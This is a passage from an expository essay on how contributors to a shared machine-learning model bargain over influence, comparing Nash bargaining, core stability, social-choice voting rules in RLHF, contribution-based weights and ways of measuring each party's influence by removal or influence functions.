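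Firms pool their data because each has too little. Suppose A and B each want a value of 0 and C wants 3, and each can estimate its preferred value from its own data with an expected squared error of 6. Averaging the three estimates cuts the random error to 2, but it centres the model on 1, which adds a squared error of 1 for A and B and 4 for C. A's and B's total errors fall from 6 to 3, while C's stays at 6, so C has no reason to join on equal terms. Under Nash bargaining in which each contributor keeps its solo model if talks fail, C gets 43% of the weight and the model is centred on 1.29. C's error falls to 5 and the others' to 3.76. With the same data, but with no model for anyone if talks fail, the model would be centred on 1.16. C does better when it has a solo model to fall back on because it can credibly threaten to leave.

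Groups can threaten to leave together as well. Chaudhury and colleagues call a model core-stable if no group S out of n contributors can find another model θ′ for which

(|S|/n) × uᵢ(θ′) ≥ uᵢ(θ) for everyone in S, with a strict inequality for at least one

where uᵢ is contributor i's score. A group of one can leave only if a third of its best score beats what it has now, and a group of two needs two thirds. In the example, C blocks any model below 0.55, and A and B together block any above 1.73. The median fails this test because it gives C a score of 0, when a third of C's best score is 3. The other four standards all pass, so core stability rules out extreme results without choosing between the rest.

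The factor |S|/n is a rough stand-in for a breakaway group's smaller amount of data, and it may be far off. If C had enough data to score 6 alone, it would leave unless the model were at least 1.27, which rules out both equal weights and Nash bargaining with no model as the fallback.

Chaudhury and colleagues proved that maximising the product of scores gives a core-stable model if the losses are convex. For neural networks, they guarantee only approximate core stability, and only in comparison with nearby models. In one test with three contributors and a standard set of photographs, ordinary averaging gave scores of 0.25, 3.25 and 3.46. Maximising the product gave 1.63, 3.17 and 3.32, so the worst-served contributor gained much more than the others lost. When they added noise to two contributors' photographs, the contributor with the noisiest data gained most, which fits a little awkwardly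 with the method's aim of limiting the effect of bad data, although the other two lost very little.

A stricter standard is that no training step should make any contributor worse off. *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) describes methods that choose the weights in each round to guarantee this. In the example, no step between 0 and 3 helps everyone, so training stops as soon as the model enters that range. Which contributor the result favors therefore depends on the starting model. A model that starts at −2 stops at 0, and one that starts at 5 stops at 3.

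### Counting preferences as votes

When contributors supply judgments about what a model should say, settling their disagreements looks more like holding an election than striking a bargain. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences into a collective decision. They point out that any method that trains one model on conflicting judgments already contains a voting rule, even if nobody chose it.

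The median is one option from that theory. It resists exaggeration, but in the example it gives A and B everything they want, while C would get the same model if it had never joined.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary RLHF, with unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward model, ranks answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is how often people prefer it to another answer drawn at random. This rewards answers that many people find acceptable, but it also makes the result depend on which alternatives are compared.

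That gives a contributor another way to gain influence. Suppose the choice is between the answers 0 and 3, and C adds two slightly worse versions of its favourite, 3.1 and 3.2. An answer earns a point each time a contributor prefers it to another:

| Answer | Points from A and B (each) | Points from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

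C's favourite now wins, although A and B still prefer 0 to all the others. Language models easily produce many versions of the same answer, so whoever supplies the answers for comparison can affect the result without lying about any preference. Removing exact copies wouldn't prevent this.

Nash bargaining needs information that votes don't provide. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but Nash bargaining multiplies the values, which favours the first answer. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild assumptions, and a consortium can ask each member for thousands.

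Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that standard methods give narrow majorities too much influence. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer and 49.9% another, RLHF with no penalty for leaving the starting model gives the first answer every time. They propose that each group's favourite answer should appear at least roughly in proportion to the group's size, and that there should be a limit, tied to a group's true size, on what it can gain by lying.

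Strict proportionality would make the model in the example produce 0 two thirds of the time and 3 the rest of the time. A and B would each have an expected loss of 3, and C would have an expected loss of 6. All three would prefer a model that always produced 1, which gives them losses of 1, 1 and 4. Proportional answers make more sense when no compromise is available, as when a bank must either block a payment or allow it. Even then, the bank could by chance treat two customers in the same position differently.

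### Should influence follow contribution?

Firms that have spent years collecting data might reasonably expect more say than firms that bring almost nothing. Giving firms influence in proportion to their contribution rewards that investment and could bring in data they would otherwise withhold. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's models, the firm with the most data often gains least from sharing it, and a consortium can offer such a firm a larger say over the model without paying it. That firm may also have the most customers, and so the most to lose if the model works badly.

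Chaudhury and colleagues' weighted version of core stability could accommodate this argument. It guarantees each contributor a fraction of its best possible score equal to that contributor's share of the total weight, and they mention dataset size as one possible weight.

Critics can object that proportional weights give large incumbents control over how the model behaves. A large bank could get a model that suits its own customers, attract customers from smaller banks, and so gain more data and influence. Proportional weights also don't guarantee proportional power. When a weighted majority decides, firms with 49%, 49% and 2% of the weight are equally powerful because any two form a majority.

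Defenders could reply that a consortium can let influence rise with contribution, but less than proportionally. If two firms have 9,000 and 1,000 records, weights based on the square root of dataset size give them 75% and 25% of the influence instead of 90% and 10%. But this brings back the incentive to register under several names, and the large firm may decide that 75% is too little to justify joining.

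Using measured contributions as weights also causes problems when the contributions are negative. If the test covers only the target of 0, C's Shapley value is −1.08 out of a total of 8, which makes its weight about −14%. The weighted average is then −0.41, and all three contributors would prefer a model at 0. If the test covers only the target of 3, A and B have negative weights and the model ends up at 4.15, beyond even what C wants. Negative values make sense in payments, as a charge for causing harm, but when used as votes they push the model away from whatever the contributor asks for.

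Negative contributions occur in practice. After Norwegian publishers asked for compensation, the government commissioned a study of how much their texts improve language models. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) found that adding books and newspapers together tended to help, but that fiction seemed to make the models worse. The tests covered skills such as summarising, translating and answering questions, but not writing fiction. A novelist could accept that those results justify a small payment and still object to novelists being given negative weight in decisions about how a model writes.

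Treating negative values as zero keeps the model between 0 and 3, but it gives C no influence if the test favours A and B, and complete control if the test favours C. Positive values also reflect the test's bias. Changing the test from two-thirds weight on 0 to an even split would move the contribution-weighted model from 0.68 to 1.35. Guaranteeing every member a minimum weight would reduce these swings, but the members would have to agree on that minimum separately from any measure of contribution.

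Contribution-weighted control also leaves out people who contribute nothing but are affected by the model, such as a customer whose payments it blocks. Conitzer and colleagues instead define the stakeholders as everyone the system will affect, and suggest consulting a representative sample if asking everyone is impractical. They leave open whether all opinions should count equally, since some evaluators may have more expertise. However, having more expertise is a different reason for extra weight than owning more data.

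Being able to change banks gives customers much less influence when the banks share a model, because a customer whom one bank wrongly flags may have the same problem at the next. A consortium could give a panel of customers a fixed weight, or a regulator could require it to do so.

Many of the arguments for rewarding contributors support paying them rather than giving them control. A payment can cover the cost of a bank's data, while a separate rule determines how much its customers' interests count. But a bank that cares more about the model's behaviour than about money, and has enough data to leave, can threaten to do so unless it gets more influence. That extra influence would reflect its bargaining power, which may have little to do with what it deserves.

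### Measuring influence by removal

A consortium that has agreed on each party's share of influence would want to know whether the trained model reflects those shares. The most direct check is to retrain the model without one party's data and compare the two models. *GUDA* (2026) defines a group's influence on an image generator this way, but approximates the retrained model by making the original unlearn the group's data.

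The effect of removing a contributor depends on both its weight and what the other contributors want. With equal weights in the example, removing C moves the model from 1 to 0, but removing A moves it only to 1.5. C appears to have twice A's influence because nobody else wants what it wants. Removing A and B together moves the model to 3, four times as far as removing either alone. A consortium that tested one member at a time would therefore underestimate the influence of a group of like-minded members.

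Another approach is to keep a party's data but change the outcome it prefers. If any one of the three parties switched its preferred value between 0 and 3, the model would move by 1, which correctly shows that they have equal weight. Banks could run this test by reversing one bank's labels for doubtful payments and retraining the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) similarly compares how deleting, emphasising and rewriting the same training examples affects language models.

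Retraining takes a lot of compute but is feasible for a few large contributors. De la Rosa and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each, using 270,000 GPU-hours in total. Training one from scratch on their standard dataset took about 50,000 GPU-hours. A consortium of five would therefore need roughly 300,000 to train one model on everyone's data and five more that each leave out one member's data. To measure the effects of particular kinds of text, De la Rosa and colleagues gave the finished standard model some extra training on each kind, which took 4,800 to 9,100 GPU-hours. This method uses much less compute, but it measures the effect of adding data at the end of training rather than including it throughout.

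Measuring the influence of individual records this way is much harder, because chance differences between training runs can hide such small effects. To check the influence of 50 examples on a small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 training runs.

Influence functions try to predict the effect of removal from a single trained model. The estimated influence of a training example z on the model's loss for another example z′ is

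∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The two gradients show how each example would push the parameters, and their product is large when the examples push in similar directions. H measures the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move.

This formula describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, but removing a whole contributor is a much larger change. In the example, it predicts that removing C would move the model by 0.67, when the true figure is 1, and that removing A and B together would also move it by 0.67, when the true figure is 2. The errors are this large even though the losses are exactly quadratic, so a consortium of three or five should check some of these estimates by retraining before relying on them.

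*Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning* (Xue, Niu and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for estimating the influence of whole contributors. In each round, the server calculates how the average would change without a contributor's update. It then adds the effect of that contributor's absence from earlier rounds, because the others would have started from a different model. The error can grow exponentially in neural networks, so the method drops part of the carried-over effect. In the hardest test, the correlation between estimated and true effects on the loss was 0.62. The method also conflicts with secure aggregation.

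Recent tests of influence functions on language models give mixed results. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then tested whether influence functions could find those sentences when the full model had learned something the other hadn't. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained it, but for another the best result was 30%. A simple keyword search found the second pattern every time.

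Facts were harder. At most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. Many of the others mentioned only one, which may still have helped the model learn. Removing the supporting sentences and retraining lowered accuracy on facts by less than four percentage points, from about 20%, so the models could often get the answer from other text. If two rivals' data support the same behaviour, removing either rival's data may therefore have almost no effect.

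Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation or misplaced blame. Their models were small, but they cite earlier work that also had trouble tracing facts to the documents behind them in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes other recent evidence that influence estimates can poorly predict the effects of changing a language model's training data.

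A modular design makes removal much easier to test. Anyone running Shi and colleagues' model can switch off one owner's expert and compare the answers. Five banks with an expert each could test all 32 combinations, including those that leave out several like-minded banks at once, and see how each answers a customer who asks for a refund.
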